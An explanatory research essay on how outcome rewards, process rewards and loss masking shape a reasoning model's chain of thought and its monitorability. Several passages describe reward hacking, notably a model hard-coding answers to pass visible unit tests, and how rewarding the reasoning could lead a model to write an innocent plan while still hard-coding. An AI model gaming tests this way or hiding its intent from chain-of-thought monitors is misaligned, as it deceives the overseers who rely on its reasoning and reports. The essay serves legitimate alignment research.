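# Training on outputs versus chain of thought: what each can and cannot shape in a language model

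## The parts of a reasoning model's response and what training can act on

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning text the chain of thought (CoT). The visible output is the answer or action that follows, which users or software tools receive. Developers can aim training at either part. They can reward correct answers regardless of how the model reached them, reward the reasoning itself, or have the model imitate example responses and choose which part of each example it learns from. The choice also matters for safety, because people and automated monitors now read chains of thought for signs of error or misconduct that the output does not show, and training may change what they find.

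### Three layers of one response

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a coding task in which the parts of a response are easy to tell apart. The model receives a programming problem and two unit tests, each of which runs the code on a given input and compares the result with the right answer. The researchers hold back a third test. The training reward depends only on the two tests in the prompt, so code that works only for those two inputs gets the same reward as a real solution.

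Suppose the problem asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and the two tests are that "banana" gives 3 and "sky" gives 0. A model might write in its chain of thought: "The tests use only two words. Return 3 for banana, otherwise 0." The visible output is then:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    return 3 if word == "banana" else 0
```

The code passes both tests but fails a held-back test, where the input "Audio" should give 4. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

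The model's internal computation produces both texts. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers derived from the text so far, and these determine which token is likely to come next. Whatever led the model towards the shortcut happened in this computation, and the sentence about the two words may describe it accurately, partly or not at all.

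Only formatting separates the chain of thought from the output. In its response-format guide for the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) describes an "analysis" channel for the chain of thought and a "final" channel for the answer, each opened by special marker tokens. The essay *What Is Reasoning* says that reasoning traces "really are just text", which a parser routes into a separate stream. The model generates both the chain of thought and the output with the same weights (its learned parameters). Users of commercial models often see a third text, the provider's summary of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that this summary may omit the hedging and backtracking that a monitor would need.

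### What each kind of training touches

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers refine models after their initial training on bulk text, notes that SFT uses the same loss function as that initial training, on different data and with different masking. At each position the trainer takes the probability that the model assigned to the example's next token and adjusts the weights to raise it. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the tokens of the example response and $\theta$ for the weights, training minimises

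$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens included in the loss and 0 for tokens the developer leaves out. Setting it to 0 is called loss masking. Developers routinely mask the prompt so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users will ask.

For the vowel problem, a response might pair the reasoning "lower-case the word, then count the letters that are in aeiou" with a function that does so. A developer who wants to train on the code alone can either remove the reasoning or keep it in the sequence and mask it from the loss. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics problems in Bangla, compared training on reasoning plus answer with training on the answer alone, with the reasoning removed. *Why2Speak* (2026) kept reasoning that the model had generated earlier in the sequence and masked it, so that only the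 final decision entered the loss while the reasoning still informed it. Developers can mask other parts of a response too. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masked wrong first attempts and trained on the critique and revision that followed. Masking keeps tokens out of the loss, but training can still change the weights that produce them, since the same weights also write the code. Spillover is a change in one part of the response that comes from training on the other part.

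Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example response. The model generates its own attempts, and a program, a person or another model scores them. The update then makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. An outcome reward is a score computed from the visible output alone. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a compiler and predefined test cases to score the model's programs and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Training sampled 16 attempts per question and compared each attempt's score with the group's average. This comparison gives one number per attempt, which applies to all its tokens. In the vowel example, passing the two tests therefore reinforces the sentence "Return 3 for banana" together with the code, although nobody scored the sentence.

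A process reward is a score computed from the reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, grade-school maths problems. Human annotators marked the first step with a major mistake in each solution, and a reward model learned from these marks to predict whether the steps so far were correct. Such a reward could penalise the plan to hard-code the vowel counts even though the resulting code passes. Process rewards can also be based on qualities other than correctness. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists rewards for shorter reasoning, a certain style and the absence of offensive content.

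Applied to the vowel problem, the methods compare as follows.

| Training | What the developer supplies or scores | Tokens that the update acts on directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on the full response | Example reasoning and example code | Reasoning and code |
| SFT on the answer alone | Example code, no reasoning | Code |
| SFT with the reasoning masked | Reasoning and code, with the loss on the code | Code |
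| RL with an outcome reward | Test results for the model's own code | Reasoning and code |
| RL with a process reward added to the total | A judgement of the model's own reasoning | Reasoning and code |

Real training runs mix these targets. For general requests, DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, and harmlessness on the entire response. It also rewarded the chain of thought for its share of words in the intended language, because earlier versions of the model had switched between English and Chinese. That reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

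### Why the model needs the text

People can read the chain of thought, and the model also uses it to store intermediate results. It does so because of a limit of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all frontier language models. To produce one token, a transformer passes activations up through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, but only what the network computed there at lower layers. Information from a high layer can reach a lower one only after the top layer produces a token and that token joins the input for the next pass. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack can carry out therefore has to use written tokens. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought in this role as working memory.

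*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering without writing intermediate tokens, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, a class called AC⁰. If it first writes $T$ intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can compute. One of the paper's test problems is like tracking the order of five cups through a long series of shuffles. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before, and nobody knows a way to compress the series into a few parallel steps. In the experiments, transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers to solve such problems or failed outright, while shallow ones succeeded when they could write down the steps. *The Expressive Power of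 Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the input length adds a clear new ability, whereas a much smaller number adds little.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they do not establish how much computation a particular model can do before it must write. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure of this called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation that can run without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token. The paper calculates upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 elementary operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The bounds barely depend on how much text the model has read; for the smallest model, doubling the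 text adds eight operations. An elementary operation is roughly one addition or multiplication, so thousands of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning in the everyday sense.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a measure closely related to the architectural limit mostly follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly over recent years. The length of task that models can complete within the limit, without any chain of thought, has grown faster, doubling roughly every year according to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff). The difficulty at which a task requires written reasoning has therefore been rising.

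Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. The first is necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing. The second is propensity, where the model could do the task without writing but tends to write anyway. The vowel shortcut is a case of propensity. A capable model could produce that one-line function with no preamble, so a monitor that catches the plan in the chain of thought relies on a habit that training could remove without making the model any worse at the task. A long cyberattack that requires planning would be a better candidate for necessity.

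Even when a model needs to write out reasoning to complete a task, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. The incriminating part could stay in the activations while the text shows harmless calculations. People also might not understand the text, though Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models learn from human writing to use words roughly as humans do. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

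### Faithful, monitorable, or only one of these

Faithfulness and monitorability are two properties of a chain of thought that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is the extent to which the text reflects what led the model to its output. Li, Ma and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, requiring that the activations encode the content of a reasoning step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing or will do. It depends on the reader and has to be measured against a baseline. For instance, Anwar and colleagues measure how much more accurately a monitor predicts a property of the output when it sees the chain of thought as well as the prompt.

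Researchers usually test faithfulness and monitorability through behaviour, because they cannot simply look up what led to an output. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured faithfulness by testing whether the chain of thought helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. It measured monitorability by changing something that altered the model's answer, then checking whether a monitor that read only the chain of thought could detect the influence.

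The two sentences of reasoning in the vowel example are useful even though they are incomplete. They leave out whether the network considered a loop that counts the vowels and why it produced the shortcut instead. A reader can still learn from them, before seeing any code, that the function will fail on other words. If the model had written "loop over the letters and count the vowels" and then produced the same hard-coded line, the trace would have misled the reader into expecting the function to work on any word.

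Conversely, a monitor can fail on a trace that a better reader could use. Li, Ma and colleagues had models analyse code for security flaws and gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury graded 42% of one 14-billion-parameter model's analyses correctly, while always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted the false claim that embedded null characters would cause a buffer overflow, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two human experts working from similar material agreed with each other moderately well. The study also found some causal evidence that the written reasoning matched the computation. Removing an activation pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when random patterns were removed.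 This margin is small, but the jury's failure doesn't weaken the evidence.

Other researchers doubt that much of the written text matters to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reported work in which cutting half of the reasoning barely hurt performance. That result is compatible with the working-memory argument, which requires only that some tokens carry the calculation when a task is hard enough. Much of the remaining text could be padding, and easy tasks may need none of the text.

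Under a pure outcome reward, developers do not supervise the chain of thought directly, but its contribution to rewarded answers still shapes it. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the model's activations in this respect. It may therefore contain things that a model would lose reward for showing in its output, including an intention to misbehave, which makes it worth reading. The lack of direct supervision also has a practical drawback. OpenAI tells developers not to show gpt-oss's chain of thought to users, because its training did not hold that text to the safety standards of the final output.

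How useful the arrangement is depends on how separate the two parts are. The same weights produce both, and the output is conditioned on the reasoning before it. This raises three questions: whether rewarding outputs also changes the unscored reasoning, whether training the reasoning changes what a model does or only how it describes what it does, and whether a developer can train one part without changing the other.

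## How a reward on the output reaches the chain of thought

A reward on the output also trains the chain of thought, because the two form one sampled sequence and reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of the whole sequence. The two also share weights, so training the output can change the chain of thought.

### Splitting the gradient

Write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the visible output. The model first samples $z$ with probability $\pi(z \mid x)$ and then $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x, z)$, so the probability of the full response is the product of the two. With an outcome reward $R(y)$, training tries to raise the average reward

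$$J = \sum_{z,\,y} \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)\, R(y).$$

To do so, the trainer needs the gradient $\nabla J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises $J$ fastest. The reward for a given output doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities need differentiating. For any probability, $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. This identity turns the sum back into an average over responses that the model itself generates, which the trainer can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the result splits into two parts:

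$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big)\big].$$

The number $b$ is a baseline, such as the group average that DeepSeek-AI used. Because probabilities sum to 1, the expected value of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero, so subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged on average. The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It also makes attempts that score below average less probable, whereas without it their probability would still rise, but by less.

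The answer term, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$, changes what the model writes after a given chain of thought. If the code passed, that code becomes more likely to follow that reasoning. The reasoning term, $\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)$, changes which chain of thought the model writes. It has the same multiplier, $R(y) - b$, even though the score depends only on $y$. Since $\log \pi(z \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, every reasoning token in a successful attempt gets the same multiplier, whether it was part of the calculation or padding.

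What the reasoning term favours becomes clearer after averaging over the outputs that could follow a given chain of thought. Let $Q(z)$ be the average reward of those outputs. The reasoning term then equals

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(Q(z) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\big].$$

A chain of thought becomes more probable if the outputs that tend to follow it earn more reward than average. Other properties of the text, such as honesty, correctness and readability, affect the update only if they affect that reward. Korbak and colleagues compare unsupervised reasoning to activations on the same basis, since training shapes both through what they contribute to the output.

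### A worked example

Suppose the model is solving a harder coding problem than counting vowels, and it reasons in one of two styles. In style A it plans around the visible tests, and its code passes with probability 0.9. In style B it plans a general solution, which passes with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented. The model uses style A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is an adjustable number, the log-odds of A. For now, we hold the two success rates fixed.

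The average reward is $0.9p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.4p$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.4\,p(1-p).$$

The 0.4 is the gap between the two styles' success rates. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how much the model varies its style. It is largest when the model uses both styles equally often and zero when it uses only one, because then there is no other style to compare it with.

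At $p = 0.5$, the gradient is 0.1. With a step size of 5, the first update raises $\theta$ by 0.5 and $p$ to 0.62. The second raises $p$ to 0.73, and two more raise it to 0.84. By then the pass rate has risen from 70% to 84%, and the model mostly plans around the tests.

A real run estimates this gradient from samples. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, eight in each style, and seven of the A attempts and four of the B attempts pass. The average score is 11/16, or about 0.69, so each passing attempt gets a multiplier of +0.31 and each failing attempt −0.69. The multipliers add up to +1.5 for the A attempts and −1.5 for the B attempts. The estimated gradient is 0.094, close to the exact 0.1. The update also reinforces the four B attempts that passed, but style B becomes less likely overall because the penalties on its four failures outweigh that reinforcement.

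If both styles succeed equally often, the gradient is zero for every $p$, so the outcome reward favors neither. For example, if the model hard-codes answers equally well whether or not it admits this in its reasoning, the reward puts no pressure on it to hide the plan or to keep admitting it. The lack of pressure to hide the plan is the main argument for leaving chains of thought unscored. But because each update uses a finite sample, $p$ still changes slightly by chance, and the reward does not correct these changes.

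### Adding a reward for the reasoning

A developer who dislikes style A could pay the model for style B. Add a reward $\lambda$ whenever the chain of thought is in style B, whatever code follows. The average reward becomes $0.9p + (0.5 + \lambda)(1-p)$, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = (0.4 - \lambda)\,p(1-p).$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$ the model still moves towards A, at half the speed. At 0.4 the two rewards cancel. At 0.6 the direction reverses, and with the same step size $p$ goes from 0.50 to 0.44 to 0.38. The pass rate falls from 70% to 65% over those two updates, because the combined reward now favors a style that passes less often. DeepSeek-AI's reward for keeping to one language also lowered performance.

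The threshold of 0.4 is specific to this problem. On a problem where general solutions pass only 20% of the time, the gap is 0.7 and a $\lambda$ of 0.6 is too small. A developer training on many thousands of problems can't know all these gaps, so a single bonus will be larger than necessary on some problems and too small on others.

The example has so far left out the answer term by holding the success rates fixed. In practice training also changes what the model does after writing in each style. Let $q$ be the pass rate after style B, with its own log-odds $\varphi$, and keep the rate after A at 0.9. Differentiating the average reward gives

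$$\frac{dJ}{d\varphi} = (1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

The factor $1-p$ appears because the model is trained to write code after style B only when it uses style B. Without the bonus, and with the same step size for both parameters, $q$ rises from 0.50 to 0.65 to 0.74 over two updates. This narrows the gap, and $p$ reaches only 0.69, compared with 0.73 before.

That rise in $q$ could come from the model getting better at writing general solutions, or from it continuing to write general plans and then hard-coding the answers anyway. Both kinds of code pass the tests, so both get the same reward. With the bonus, the highest total reward is $1 + \lambda$, for a chain of thought in style B followed by code that passes. On problems that the model can't solve properly, it can still get this total by writing a general plan and then hard-coding the answers. The bonus therefore controls how often the model writes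 B, but doesn't ensure that the code follows the plan.

### The route through shared weights

Supervised fine-tuning fits into the same algebra. For an example response with reasoning $z$ and answer $y$, the loss is a sum over the tokens of each:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}).$$

Lowering this loss moves the weights along $\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$, which is also the bracketed term in the policy gradient. This basic form of reinforcement learning therefore amounts to fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, each weighted by its score minus the baseline.

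If a developer masks the reasoning, the first sum drops out. If separate networks wrote the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning would then stay as it was. Because the same weights write both, a small update of size $\eta$ on the answer alone changes the log-probability of any chain of thought $z'$ on any prompt $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(z' \mid x') \approx \eta\; \nabla \log \pi(z' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z).$$

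The dot product measures how much the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the answer makes that chain of thought more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Spillover occurs unless the product is zero. There is no general reason to expect a product of zero, because the same layers produce both kinds of text, though the product may often be small.

Three parameters are enough to show the effect. Let the log-odds that the model plans around the tests in its reasoning be $a + s$, and the log-odds that it writes test-specific code be $c + s$. The shared parameter $s$ stands for whatever the two have in common, such as a general inclination towards shortcuts. All three parameters start at zero, so both probabilities are 0.5. Fine-tuning on one example of test-specific code, with the reasoning masked and a step size of 1, gives a gradient of 0.5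 for both $c$ and $s$ and zero for $a$. The probability of test-specific code rises to 0.73. The probability of planning around the tests also rises, to 0.62, even though no reasoning token entered the loss.

Without $s$, the reasoning would have stayed at 0.5. How much a real model's reasoning and output depend on shared parameters is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between traits. The algebra doesn't determine even the sign of the spillover, so masking experiments are needed to measure it.

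Developers can also mask the reasoning in reinforcement learning, by dropping the reasoning term and keeping the answer term. In the example with two styles and separate parameters, $p$ would then stay at 0.5 no matter how often style A succeeded, and only the code written after each style would improve. Masking limits the pressure on the chain of thought, but it also removes the mechanism that improves the model's reasoning. The update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

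### The chain of thought as a latent variable

Statisticians use the term latent variable for a quantity that helps to produce the data but doesn't appear in it. The chain of thought fits this description when a dataset contains questions and correct answers but no reasoning. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) built a training method on this idea, called TRICE. The probability that the model gives the correct answer $y^*$ is a sum over every chain of thought it might have written on the way:

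$$P(y^* \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y^* \mid x, z).$$

The aim is to raise the logarithm of this probability. Its gradient contains the familiar bracket, with the average now taken over chains of thought that led to the correct answer:

$$\nabla \log P(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P(z \mid x,\, y^*)}\big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

In the worked example, passing the tests counts as the correct answer. Style A makes up half of all attempts but 64% (0.45/0.70) of those that pass. Training on the passing attempts moves $p$ from 50% towards 64%. The gradient is the difference, 0.14, which is the earlier 0.1 divided by the pass rate of 0.70.

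That relation holds whenever the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On any single prompt, the latent-variable gradient is the policy gradient divided by $P(y^* \mid x)$, so the two point in the same direction, but the latent-variable gradient gives more relative weight to prompts the model rarely solves. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, it is a hundred times as large as the policy gradient. On each prompt, an outcome reward thus trains the reasoning in the same direction as a procedure designed to infer reasoning from answers.

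The practical difficulty is finding chains of thought that lead to the correct answer on hard problems, where most samples fail. TRICE keeps one chain of thought in memory for each training problem. To produce the first one, the model sees the correct answer and writes reasoning for it. The model then attempts the problem without seeing the answer, and its new reasoning replaces the stored reasoning only if the attempt is correct. Training then makes the stored reasoning more probable. The gradient is somewhat biased because the stored reasoning may come from an earlier state of the model. According to the paper, this bias should shrink as accuracy improves and the stored reasoning is replaced more often, particularly if the training updates also get smaller.

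Later methods build on the same view. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) discusses TRICE alongside LaTRO (2024), in which a model generates candidate chains of thought, scores them by task success and reinforces the best. It also discusses BoLT (2025), which infers the reasoning behind existing text and uses it for continued pre-training.

Treating the chain of thought as a latent variable shows that training keeps reasoning that makes the correct answer likely, whether it is a valid proof or a flawed argument that reliably ends in the right number. It is easy to see how flawed arguments could arise in the hinted start, since the model there writes reasoning for an answer it has already seen. Later unhinted attempts can replace that reasoning, but they also only have to reach the correct answer.

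### Why some habits of reasoning spread

The example has two styles and one prompt, while a real run has a great many of both. The formula extends easily to more styles. Give each style $k$ its own weight, so that its probability $\pi_k$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_k}$. The gradient for its log-weight is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = \pi_k\,(Q_k - J),$$

which is how common the style is, multiplied by how far its average reward exceeds the overall average. With two styles this again gives $0.4p(1-p)$ for style A.

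This formula is closely related to the replicator equation used in biology and game theory. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives that equation from a population in which individuals meet at random and copy each other's type with a probability equal to that type's payoff. The share of each type then grows at a rate equal to its share times the difference between its payoff and the average. In the replicator equation this product changes the share itself, whereas in the policy gradient it changes the log-weight. The difference is large for rare behaviours. If style A starts at 1%, the policy gradient with a step size of 5 needs about 55 updates to bring it to 50%, even though A passes far more often. The replicator equation would take only a few steps of the same size.

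A habit that is already common therefore has a large head start over an equally useful one that is rare. Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways the starting model affects the outcome of reinforcement learning. Developers shape the starting model partly through supervised fine-tuning. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) says they train on full reasoning traces at this stage to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. In the example, imitating these traces sets the initial $p$, and the outcome reward then amplifies it. However, a rare habit's slow start matters less in a long run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the company's language model generated more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

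None of this explains which habits prevail when a model trains on many kinds of task at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this question. It examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures drive the change. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as measurable quantities, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. Until now, most arguments about whether training produces misaligned traits have been qualitative. With measurements, a developer could in principle find the pressure that makes a bad trait more common and remove it.

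The framework also predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments (the separate tasks or settings in which a model trains). Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model can reason about what the grader will check and act on that in almost any environment. Such reasoning may well appear in the chain of thought, and by the derivation above, an outcome reward reinforces it whenever it raises the reward, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself.

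The essay *Physics of RL* gives a simple model of how this could happen. It sorts attempts into those that reason about reward and those that rely on a local skill suited to the task. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by earning more from the start, like style A in the example, or by starting level and improving faster, which the essay calls learnability. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, as with the pass rate after style B.

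Variety matters because of transfer, the extent to which an update in one environment carries over to others. Suppose, for illustration, that an update to the reward-seeking habit carries over to each other environment at a tenth of its strength, and an update to a local skill at a hundredth. With 50 equally similar environments, the habit is reinforced $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$ times as much as it would be by one environment's updates alone, and the local skill about 1.5 times as much. If the compute is fixed, each environment receives only a fiftieth of the updates, so both are learned more slowly in each environment, but the habit is still reinforced about four times as much as the skill. In the essay's simulations, a habit that is rarer at the start needs more varied training before it dominates, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic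 scales.

The result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, which it concedes is probably unrealistic. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking draws on local skills, a model would gain more by improving those skills directly. Another exchange in the comments brought up arithmetic, which also transfers widely but has nothing to do with seeking reward. The arithmetic example seems to me to narrow the conclusion more than it undermines it, because variety in training favours general habits of reasoning, many of which developers want.

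Direct evidence on reward-seeking is still mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on checkable rewards, and did not find it. A null result on one model doesn't refute the prediction, which is about how the effect changes with the variety of training. Testing that would require training runs that use the same amount of compute but vary in variety.

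## What outcome rewards do to the reasoning

An outcome reward favours whatever reasoning tends to come before rewarded outputs. The algebra does not determine whether the steps of that reasoning are valid in a real model, whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, or whose wishes the model weighs in it. Researchers have tested all three, mostly with rewards for correct answers to maths and coding problems.

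### Right answers from wrong steps

The earliest systematic evidence comes from Uesato and colleagues, who in 2022 measured two kinds of error on grade-school maths problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators. A check of the final answer alone would accept all of these flawed solutions.

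The researchers rewarded outcomes alone by showing a 70-billion-parameter model five worked examples, having it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and fine-tuning it on the solutions that reached the right number. They compared it with a model trained to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers picked one either by majority vote over the final answers or with a reward model, a second network trained to predict from the steps so far whether the final answer would be right.

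| Training | How researchers picked the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then rewarding correct final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
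| Rewarding a high reward-model score | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With majority voting, imitation and outcome rewards gave nearly the same final-answer error, but trace error was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the imitation model. These estimates are noisy. Annotators checked 200 solutions with correct final answers per model, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error, or 31.7% if one was enough. Adding outcome rewards after imitation improved the answers but did not clearly change trace error, since the rise from 11.4% to 12.1% is well within the noise.

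One of the flawed solutions answers a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. The reward depended only on the final answer, which was correct, so the nonsensical reason for multiplying by two went unpenalized.

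The reward model in the last row of the table learned only from final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the final answer internally. Training against this reward model therefore amounted to training on an estimate of whether the steps were correct, and trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that maths is a favourable case, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. If the outcome were user satisfaction, a model might improve it by manipulating the user.

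### Whether verifiable rewards improve the reasoning

Later work scaled up outcome training under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Researchers disagreed about what models learn from it. In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they started from, using Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues proposed that the base model could already produce the correct reasoning and that training only made it do so more often.

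In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that Pass@K overstates base models' reasoning ability because these models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained on maths problems with rewards for correct answers. On two years of the AIME, an American maths competition, the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are stronger evidence because they were released after the base model's training data cutoff. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it did no better than the base model on a third,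 which has many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times, because there were too many solutions to check by hand. The trained model still scored well when every verdict on a solution had to be favourable. The researchers also checked some of the hardest cases themselves, though they concede that the judge makes mistakes.

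They also proved a theorem about when answer-only rewards should improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, and $\beta$ the probability of a right answer after flawed reasoning. The training method compares each score with the group average, as DeepSeek-AI did, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. In a large group, the average multiplier is then

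$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning and } \ \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for flawed reasoning.}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, correct reasoning becomes more common. Suppose a fifth of attempts use correct reasoning, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The multipliers are then about +0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for flawed reasoning. This is the earlier comparison of two styles, with "correct" and "flawed" in place of A and B.

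This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. Wen and colleagues call this assumption logical coherence and acknowledge that it can fail, in which case training would reinforce the flawed reasoning. Even when it holds, a smaller gap weakens the push towards correct reasoning. If the model usually gets the answer right even after flawed reasoning, say with $\beta = 0.85$, the multipliers shrink to about +0.12 and −0.03, and the push is roughly an eighth as strong. As with style B, flawed reasoning declines only because enough of the attempts containing it fail.

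The training curves are consistent with this. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning rose from the first steps, on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, which left few wrong answers on those questions to penalise. But a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

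A high $\beta$ needs explaining, since a model that can't derive an answer should rarely get it right. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 9,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then looked for correct answers with unsound solutions and sorted the faults into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ when $x$ might be zero. Another was numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

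The paper is named after one type, the miracle step, where the right expression appears with no derivation. In one example, the task was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs, found that both led to contradictions, and then proposed the correct pair without deriving it. It checked that pair for $n = 1$ and declared it the only solution.

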